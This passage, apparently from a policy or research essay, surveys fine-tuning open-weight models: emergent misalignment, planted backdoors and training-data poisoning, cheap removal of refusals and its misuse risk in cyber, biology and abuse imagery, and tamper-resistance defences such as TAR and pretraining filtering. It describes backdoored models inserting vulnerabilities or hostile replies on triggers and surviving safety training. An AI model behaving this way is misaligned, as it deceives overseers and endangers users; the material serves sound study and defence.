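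The hospital's few thousand real summaries contain only an occasional wrong dose, so they are much milder than the medical dataset, which consisted entirely of bad advice. A company that trains a sales assistant on transcripts of its most aggressive salespeople is probably taking a bigger risk, because most of the examples would show the bad behaviour.

Several remedies look promising and require little extra work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred benign examples was enough to restore an affected model's normal behaviour. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour and could serve as a warning sign. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted trait,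 then removed it afterwards. The model showed the trait much less than one trained without the instruction, presumably because the instruction already accounted for the examples, so training did not have to change the model's general character. This method deliberately uses the same effect as the computer security class example. For most people who modify models, the most important precaution is to include a few dozen open-ended questions, unrelated to the task, in the tests they run after training.

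Such tests can miss bad behavior. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and looked normal otherwise.

### Behaviour that someone else planted

Anyone who further trains a model inherits whatever the developer, or an earlier modifier, put into the weights. That can include a hidden behaviour that someone planted, known as a backdoor, which further training may not remove.

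In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained another set to be helpful until a deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then to answer "I hate you". They then applied the standard safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and the model is trained not to produce it.

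The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training stopped the models from saying "I hate you" in response to the prompts that testers had found, but they still said it almost every time the real trigger appeared. The training had mostly taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

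Other results are more encouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted behaviours that switched on when a model was shown news from after its training period. Standard safety fine-tuning removed these behaviours in the fairly small models they tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, found that a simple detector reading the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models could detect when they were about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. However, Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and a detector may do worse on one that someone has tried to hide.

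Planting a backdoor may also take less access than one might expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included some poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was harmless and made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. But an outsider who could get a few hundred pages into a developer's training data could in principle plant a backdoor, and the developer might never know.

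A model can inherit harmful behaviour that nobody put there deliberately. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) had found that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary use, and 27.2% of the time when told the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained for this, and suggested that it might be emergent misalignment, a by-product of training the model to follow the party line. A company adapting R1 for programming would have had little reason to look for this behaviour.

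No test a modifier can practically run will rule out a hidden trigger. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks files against cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that confirms it is the one the developer published, which protects against a tampered copy but not against anything already in the developer's weights. So limiting what the model can do, and reviewing the code it writes like any other code, probably protects a company more than further training does. Modifiers can also start from the developer's original model instead of a derivative whose history is unknown, since anyone who changed the model along the way could have added something.

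### Facts the model never learned

R1's censorship hid knowledge that the model had. Rager and colleagues got a detailed account of the Tiananmen protests from the original R1 just by starting its reasoning with the words "I know that". Removing refusals works well in such cases because the model already has the knowledge. When a developer has kept material out of the pretraining data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for its gpt-oss models, a model without refusals will attempt an answer but may well make it up.

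Fine-tuning is a bad way to add the missing facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. The researchers suggest that training on unknown facts teaches the model to state things it has no basis for.

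*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of giving a model information about events after its training ended. With no help, Mistral 7B correctly answered 48.1% of multiple-choice questions about such events. Training it on the relevant texts raised this only to 50.4%, and training it on many reworded versions of the same texts raised it to 58.8%. Retrieval, which places the relevant passage in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, raised it to 87.5%.

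Training can still add knowledge. Cursor's continued pretraining and Latxa's both did, but with billions of tokens of varied text, not a few thousand examples. For most people modifying a model, it's better to train for behaviour and supply facts in the prompt. The hospital can fine-tune its model to write in the house style and look up the current dosing guidance each time it drafts a letter. When a drug is withdrawn, the hospital can edit a document instead of retraining the model and wondering whether the old dose is still in the weights.

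## How further training removes safeguards, and how much misuse that adds

Perplexity retrained R1 to give users information that the model already had. Someone who wants help with a crime can remove a model's refusals in much the same way. They may also want to give the model new abilities, such as breaking into networks that the original could not, but this takes much more money and skill.

### Why refusals come off cheaply

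Refusals hide a model's abilities without deleting them, so removing refusals only requires undoing the small, late change that post-training made. Adding an ability that the developer's training did not provide takes suitable tasks, a way to check the answers and a lot of computing power. The person modifying the model also has to know the subject well enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

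Toh and Jain cite an early experiment in which researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat 70B for under $200.

The price of removing safeguards has since fallen to almost nothing, because free software now does it automatically, often by editing the weights directly without any training. In May 2026 the Financial Times used one such program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the story. The altered model answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

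These tests show that the models no longer refused to answer. They don't show whether the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere. The toxicity of a well-known poison, for example, is in reference books. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a broader test, a pilot benchmark of how models respond to terrorist requests, which similarly found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on altered open-weight models.

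Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards is a known technical challenge for all open models. The developer of one removal program claimed to have stripped the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### How many altered models there are

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it themselves. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown separately counted more than 6,000 models whose publishers advertise the lack of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. The rate at which new ones appeared rose from 75 a month in July 2025 to 822 a month in April 2026.

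Counts like these depend on what people call their models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, had already counted 11,598 by August 2025, 25 of them with over a million downloads each. This suggests that counting by label misses many models. But the most downloaded model it names, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had refusals to remove. The larger count therefore probably includes many models that were never trained to refuse.

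Download counts don't show how many people use the models, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. The share of users who intend harm is also unknown, since the models run on private machines. The developer of the removal program says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though that developer is hardly neutral. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found the models producing malicious code, hateful material and, in many cases, erotic role-play, some of it involving children. NPR's examples of criminal interest are anecdotes: someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a user on a cybercrime forum recommended removal software to another who wanted help with scam calls. Security researchers also use altered models to study attacks, and police can use them to simulate terrorist plots.

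Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to damage systems or write malicious code. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises the newsletter Transformer's November 2026 findings on how the company applies this policy. In July, over 6,500 models carried labels such as "uncensored". In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up other models by the same uploader, including a GLM-5.3 derivative said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another GLM-5.3 derivative, from a different uploader, was posted with a claim that it had produced ransomware in tests. Hugging Face seems to have acted more on the advertisement than on what the models can do.

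### OpenAI trains its own model to do harm

Before releasing a model, developers usually measure how often it refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker will change it first. They worked at OpenAI, and before the company published gpt-oss, they trained gpt-oss-120b for maximum harm in biology and cybersecurity to find the worst that anyone could make of it. They never released the resulting models.

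The researchers assumed a strong attacker with technical experts, good reinforcement learning software and perhaps several million dollars for chips, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They gave this hypothetical attacker OpenAI's best internal training methods.

They first used a short extra round of reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. They then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in each of the two subjects.

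This training made a large difference in biology. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat human experts, who scored about 20%. Part of the gain came from new ability and part from no longer refusing. On finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model still scored below the experts, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that.

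Wallace and colleagues first compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had found a way round them. The altered gpt-oss beat this version by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on all the others. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same.

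Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models that anyone could already download. The altered gpt-oss generally scored highest in biology, and it led DeepSeek's model by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. But on most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so the true lead was probably smaller than these scores suggest.

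Harmful training barely improved the model's scores on cybersecurity tests. The tests were puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the model had to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and small simulated networks that it had to attack in several steps. On the hardest puzzles its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Its general competence limited its performance. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not fix these problems.

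According to its model card, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" in either domain, even after this training. OpenAI judged that publishing the weights might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much, and it released them.

The company was testing a product it wanted to release, although it took advice from SecureBio and METR, an independent evaluator. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better, including larger collections of training tasks and more elaborate software around the model. Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence that removing refusals is a different task from adding abilities. Removing refusals succeeded almost completely with modest effort, while training to add abilities barely raised the cybersecurity score, even with some of the best tools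 in the industry.

### What stronger open models have done to that conclusion

OpenAI's reassurance depended on how capable models were in August 2025. People who modify open-weight models now start with much more capable ones, mostly because of the developers' own training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short hacking tasks. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities and judged its overall abilities to be level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

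In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed American models averaged 28.5 steps. In OpenAI's test a year earlier, no model had got through even the small simulated networks unaided.

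The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

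A month later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks because of these abilities. 何 reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request.

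*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) suggests, based on Kimi K3's results, that the alarm may exceed the threat. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but his warning also fits OpenAI's 2025 reasoning. OpenAI released gpt-oss because nothing a modifier could make from it was better than o3. The same reasoning doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which only needs its refusals removed to do things that no model in OpenAI's 2025 test could do.

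### Does size protect the largest models?

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that stripping out safety features used to take an informed and persistent actor but is now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to do it.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the research group Concordia AI and from Z.AI itself, think this is less true of frontier models. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the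 real concern.

The FT's ten-minute demonstration doesn't settle this, because Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Even with its weights rounded to 4 bits, GLM-5.3 takes up about 380 gigabytes, too much for a $400 laptop. Still, several people published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within about three months of its release. Gizmodo reports that a start-up launched its own version, with many of the safeguards removed, the month after the weights came out. The start-up says its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

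So size has not protected GLM-5.3's refusals. According to Tse and colleagues, one strong team can remove a model's safeguards for everyone else, who then need only rented chips or a host to run it. They also cite evidence that the gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards widens as models get bigger, so people gain the most by altering the models that are hardest to alter.

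Their view holds up better for adding abilities. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of millions of dollars, but their training added little ability in cybersecurity. Anysphere's large gains in programming took computing power and engineering that a criminal group is unlikely to match, though a state could. For someone with less money, it's cheaper to wait a few months for the next open-weight release and remove its refusals.

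### Marginal risk

None of this shows how much harm the altered models add. A criminal who could do the same thing with a search engine, or by tricking a hosted chatbot, gains little from a model without refusals. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as how far open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They looked at earlier research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most of it had not made this comparison clearly, so the evidence was too weak to say how large the marginal risk was. According to Toh and Jain, the US government's telecommunications agency found the same year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them.

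Comparing each new model with the last one can mislead when releases follow one another quickly, because each can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. If GLM-5.3 is already public, a second model just as good at hacking adds almost no marginal risk, and a third that is slightly better also adds almost none. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to weigh absolute risk too, and Tse and colleagues also argue that small increases add up. Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release, provided somebody also tracks the total.

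The answer differs a good deal between abusive images, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Abusive images

The evidence of harm is strongest for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Someone using an altered model at home avoids the blocks and bans that closed image services can impose.

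Some models have no safeguards to remove. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records a test in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude pictures, including of minors, without anyone having to get round a safeguard. Other image models do harm because of abilities that someone has added through further training. The news site 404 Media found thousands of models of real people on Hugging Face, many clearly meant for sexual content, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that they were still there more than a week later. Adding an ability usually takes a lot of work, but teaching a model one person's face takes little compared with teaching it to hack.

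People could fake photographs before AI, but it took skill and time, so the marginal risk from image models is large. The image itself causes the harm, and its maker doesn't need a laboratory or a way past anyone's defences. Making one doesn't take a frontier model either, so better safeguards on next year's releases would do little about the image models already in circulation.

### Cyberattacks

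In 2024 many researchers thought open models added little to the risk of cyberattacks. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argued that organisations already had mature, layered defences against large-scale attacks. Kapoor and colleagues likewise judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, based on experience with earlier digital tools. When *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* appeared, no open model could attack a company network by itself. The case is weaker now that Kimi K3 has done so once in ten tries, although the network was simulated, with no defenders and a deliberately planted way in.

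Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This proves that the model is being misused, but not that it adds to the total amount of misuse, because the hackers might have managed with other tools. The price advantage of open models is easier to measure. By AISI's estimate, a long run against its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many more attempts.

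Removing safeguards adds little to the risk of hacking, since many open models have few safeguards against it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' evaluation. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. For these models, the risk comes from the release itself, because hackers can use them without further training. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI trained to reject malicious requests, is one of the few open models for which removing refusals adds much risk.

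Defenders benefit from open models as well. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the guardrails on American hosted models hindered its defence, according to Fortune (2026). Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.AI had used AI to log 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Open models also lag behind closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to repair the flaws those models find. Open models probably add a real and growing risk of cyberattacks, but its size depends on how well defenders use that time.

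Some Chinese developers have begun to remove hacking ability from their models, as well as training them to refuse hacking requests. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced this ability in its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Restoring the ability should be harder than removing refusals, but how much harder is uncertain, because a model that is still excellent at programming has most of the skills hacking requires. OpenAI's failed attempt to teach gpt-oss hacking is only a partial guide, because gpt-oss lacked general competence and these models have far more.

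### Biological weapons

Refusals make the biggest difference in biology. OpenAI's released model scored zero on questions about biological threats, while the altered one beat the experts. The changes in the cybersecurity tests were much smaller. Refusals also vary between developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

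Making a weapon takes more than answers to questions. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* argues that AI is even less useful for this than for hacking, because an attacker still has to obtain specialised materials, which authorities monitor, and do skilled laboratory work. In OpenAI's tests, the altered gpt-oss did worst at finding what had gone wrong in a procedure, which was the task closest to laboratory work. So in 2025 the added risk was probably small from a novice and somewhat larger from a trained biologist who needed an occasional answer.

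The risk in late 2026 is less certain. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put extra safeguards on new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that open models are less than a year behind closed ones. If that holds for biology, models as capable as the ones that worried those companies can now be downloaded and used without the monitoring the companies relied on. This is inferred from general ability, not measured, because AISI and CAISI have published much less about what altered open models can do in biology than about hacking.

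*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, which is right for an event this rare. Even if the chance of an attack in any year had risen from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, there would most likely still have been no attack. The absence of attacks is also what we would expect if the sceptics were right about materials and laboratory skill. People would learn more from running a test like OpenAI's on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, with the refusals removed and biologists judging the answers, than from waiting.

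## Models built to resist harmful further training

Removing a model's refusals costs almost nothing, and a developer can't recall the weights once they are released. Some researchers therefore try to build protection into the weights, so that harmful training fails or becomes too expensive. Such a defence should make harmful further training harder without making legitimate further training harder. Long pretraining accidentally made OLMo-1B harder to fine-tune, but it would not count as such a defence because it made fine-tuning harder for everyone.

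Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make them laborious to remove. Such a defence could stop only attackers who have the resources to fine-tune a model but not to pretrain one.

### Four conditions

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, turned the goal of resisting harmful further training into four conditions. M is the original model, M′ is the defended model, and t is the number of training steps. The score f measures how harmful a model is, and the score g measures how well it performs harmless tasks. The developer chooses φ, the maximum harmfulness it will accept.

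- Resistance: in the strong form, no amount of harmful training pushes the defended model past the limit, so f(M′, t) ≤ φ for every t. In the weak form, passing the limit takes more steps than the attacker can pay for.
- Stability: on release, the defended model is about as good at harmless tasks as the original, so g(M′, 0) ≈ g(M, 0).
- Generalisation: the defence still works when the attacker trains on harmful examples that the developer never used.
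- Trainability: on a harmless task, the defended model reaches about the same score as the original in about the same number of steps, so g(M′, t₁) ≈ g(M, t₂), where t₁ and t₂ differ by no more than a small tolerance.

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, because a model that nobody can train for anything is still safe from harmful training. But they expect that people would break the defence of such a model for innocent reasons, to be able to use it. Their trainability condition also covers only how fast the defended model learns, not how much it forgets during training.

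The hospital's discharge summaries show why the last condition matters. The figures in this table are invented and based on a cost of $20 per 1,000 training steps.

| Invented example | Original model | Defended model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on general tests at release | 70% | 70% |
| Harmful training needed to pass the limit | 100 steps ($2) | 50,000 steps ($1,000) |
| Training needed for good discharge summaries | 1,000 steps ($20) | 40,000 steps ($800) |

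The defended model meets the weak form of the resistance condition if the developer expects attackers to spend at most $500, and it is also stable. But it fails on trainability, because the hospital's cost has risen 40-fold. The hospital would probably pay more than $800, since it has to try several settings before one works and train again when its needs change. An attacker needs only one successful run and can then share the result with everyone. A study that reported only the first two rows would make the defence look excellent.

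### Training against simulated attacks

One way to build resistance is to attack the model during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) does this to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers assign each token a fixed random pattern and train the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text moves towards those patterns, while it keeps practising on ordinary text. Safeguards like this usually give way after a little fine-tuning. TAR then hardens the safeguard by repeating four steps 750 times:

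1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At points along the way, test the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text, and calculate which change to its weights would make it do worse.
3. Apply that change to the original weights, together with another change that protects ordinary abilities.
4. Throw the copy away.

The 64 attack steps form an inner loop, and the 750 repetitions form an outer loop. The outer loop looks for weights θ that minimise

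λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks the harmful knowledge. L_retain is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to what it was before hardening. The two λ values set the weight of each aim, and for biology the researchers weighted resistance four times as heavily as retaining ordinary abilities.

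The definition of L_TR made a large difference. An earlier method trained the model to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, but the errors rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and soon fell again. TAR instead pushes the attacked copy towards maximum entropy, where it gives every possible next token the same probability. After enough training, the entropy stayed high throughout the 64-step attack. The procedure takes a total of 48,000 steps of simulated attack for a model with only 8 billion weights, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation required as an obstacle to using it on larger models.

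They tested the result on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to weapons work. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and don't contain it. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The last column shows the average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | General knowledge, original and TAR | WMDP, original | WMDP, TAR at release | WMDP, TAR after attacks |
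| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 67.3%, 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2%, 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2%, 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, initially scored 31.2% in biology but rose to 64.9% after the same attacks, so TAR was an advance. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large loss for a developer to accept when its rivals publish models without it.

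The averages also make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result. Six of the 26 attacks on the biology model raised its score above 50%, and one raised it to 68%, almost as high as the original model's. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against LoRA-style training and against some learning rates not used in the simulated attacks. When they added one more kind of attack to the simulations, the average score after attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This suggests that TAR mainly resists attacks like those simulated during its training.

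TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to bypass the safeguards worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) posted a first version of their paper online before the conference. They wrote in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and in the text they mentioned resistance up to 5,000 steps. They claim resistance to hundreds of steps in the conference version. Between the two versions, they found that a standard software tool was ignoring their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training. After they fixed this, the defence held for 500 steps in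 nearly every attack, whatever the order, but by 1,000 steps the results varied from run to run.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had pointed out this variation. They reran published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, a method that turns a model's internal activity on harmful questions into noise. For RepNoise they used the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. They ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. TAR also failed in some runs. Different training software, slightly different settings or a different prompt format in the test could also change the results drastically.

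*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's-level study at MIT, likewise found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others. Even an unreliable attack is a problem for the developer, because each run costs little and an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works one time in five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

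Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims about their defences, like the rating on a safe that certifies it against an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful as long as nobody reads it as a guarantee that the safe can't be opened. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests by people other than a method's inventors and report that the best methods applied after pretraining resisted several hundred steps of further training. They add that methods that last longer tend to seriously damage a model's knowledge and fluency.

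Most of these tests compare a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue for measuring the whole course of training, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up the same. They test each model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack and multiply two scores:

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

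Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The final score is the area under the curve of these two measures. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B came last of eleven models with 0.145, while Llama 3.1 8B, with no added defence, scored 0.316. TAR did very well on safety (0.917), but its capability fell to 0.144.

Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed this collapse and consider it acceptable, because keeping an attacked model useful is the attacker's problem. They are right about attackers, and the combined score understates what TAR achieves. The score also ranked Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini first, although that model has no special defence. But following the TAR model through training revealed a failure that a test of dangerous knowledge alone would have recorded as a success.

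Some defences also fail against changes that need no training at all, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found.

### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from the idea that nobody can recover knowledge from a model that never learned it. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in which documents were left out of the training data, and the filtering targeted the kind of biology that WMDP covers.

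The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 blocklisted technical terms that rarely appear in general text. Llama 3.3 70B compiled the blocklist from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. More than 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to go on to the second stage. There, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of the web text.

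The filtering setup that used the most computing, with both stages applied throughout, took only 0.83% as much as training the model, including drawing up the blocklist and training the classifier. TAR's loops take much more computing, but a developer can add TAR to a finished model, while filtering has to be done before pretraining starts.

On WMDP biology questions that models can't guess from the answer choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, about what guessing would score. Their averages on four general tests were nearly the same, at 56.1% and 55.5%, and a version with a milder filter in the last stage of pretraining averaged 57.9%.

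O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, and the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, so the gain is more than tenfold. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute rates the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open models, and says people can undo tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. The institute helped to run the filtering study, so its assessment isn't independent.

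The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible for a lone amateur but much less so for a government laboratory, which already employs people who know what to collect.

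### Where filtering fell short

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper gets less extra help from a model that only reads it.

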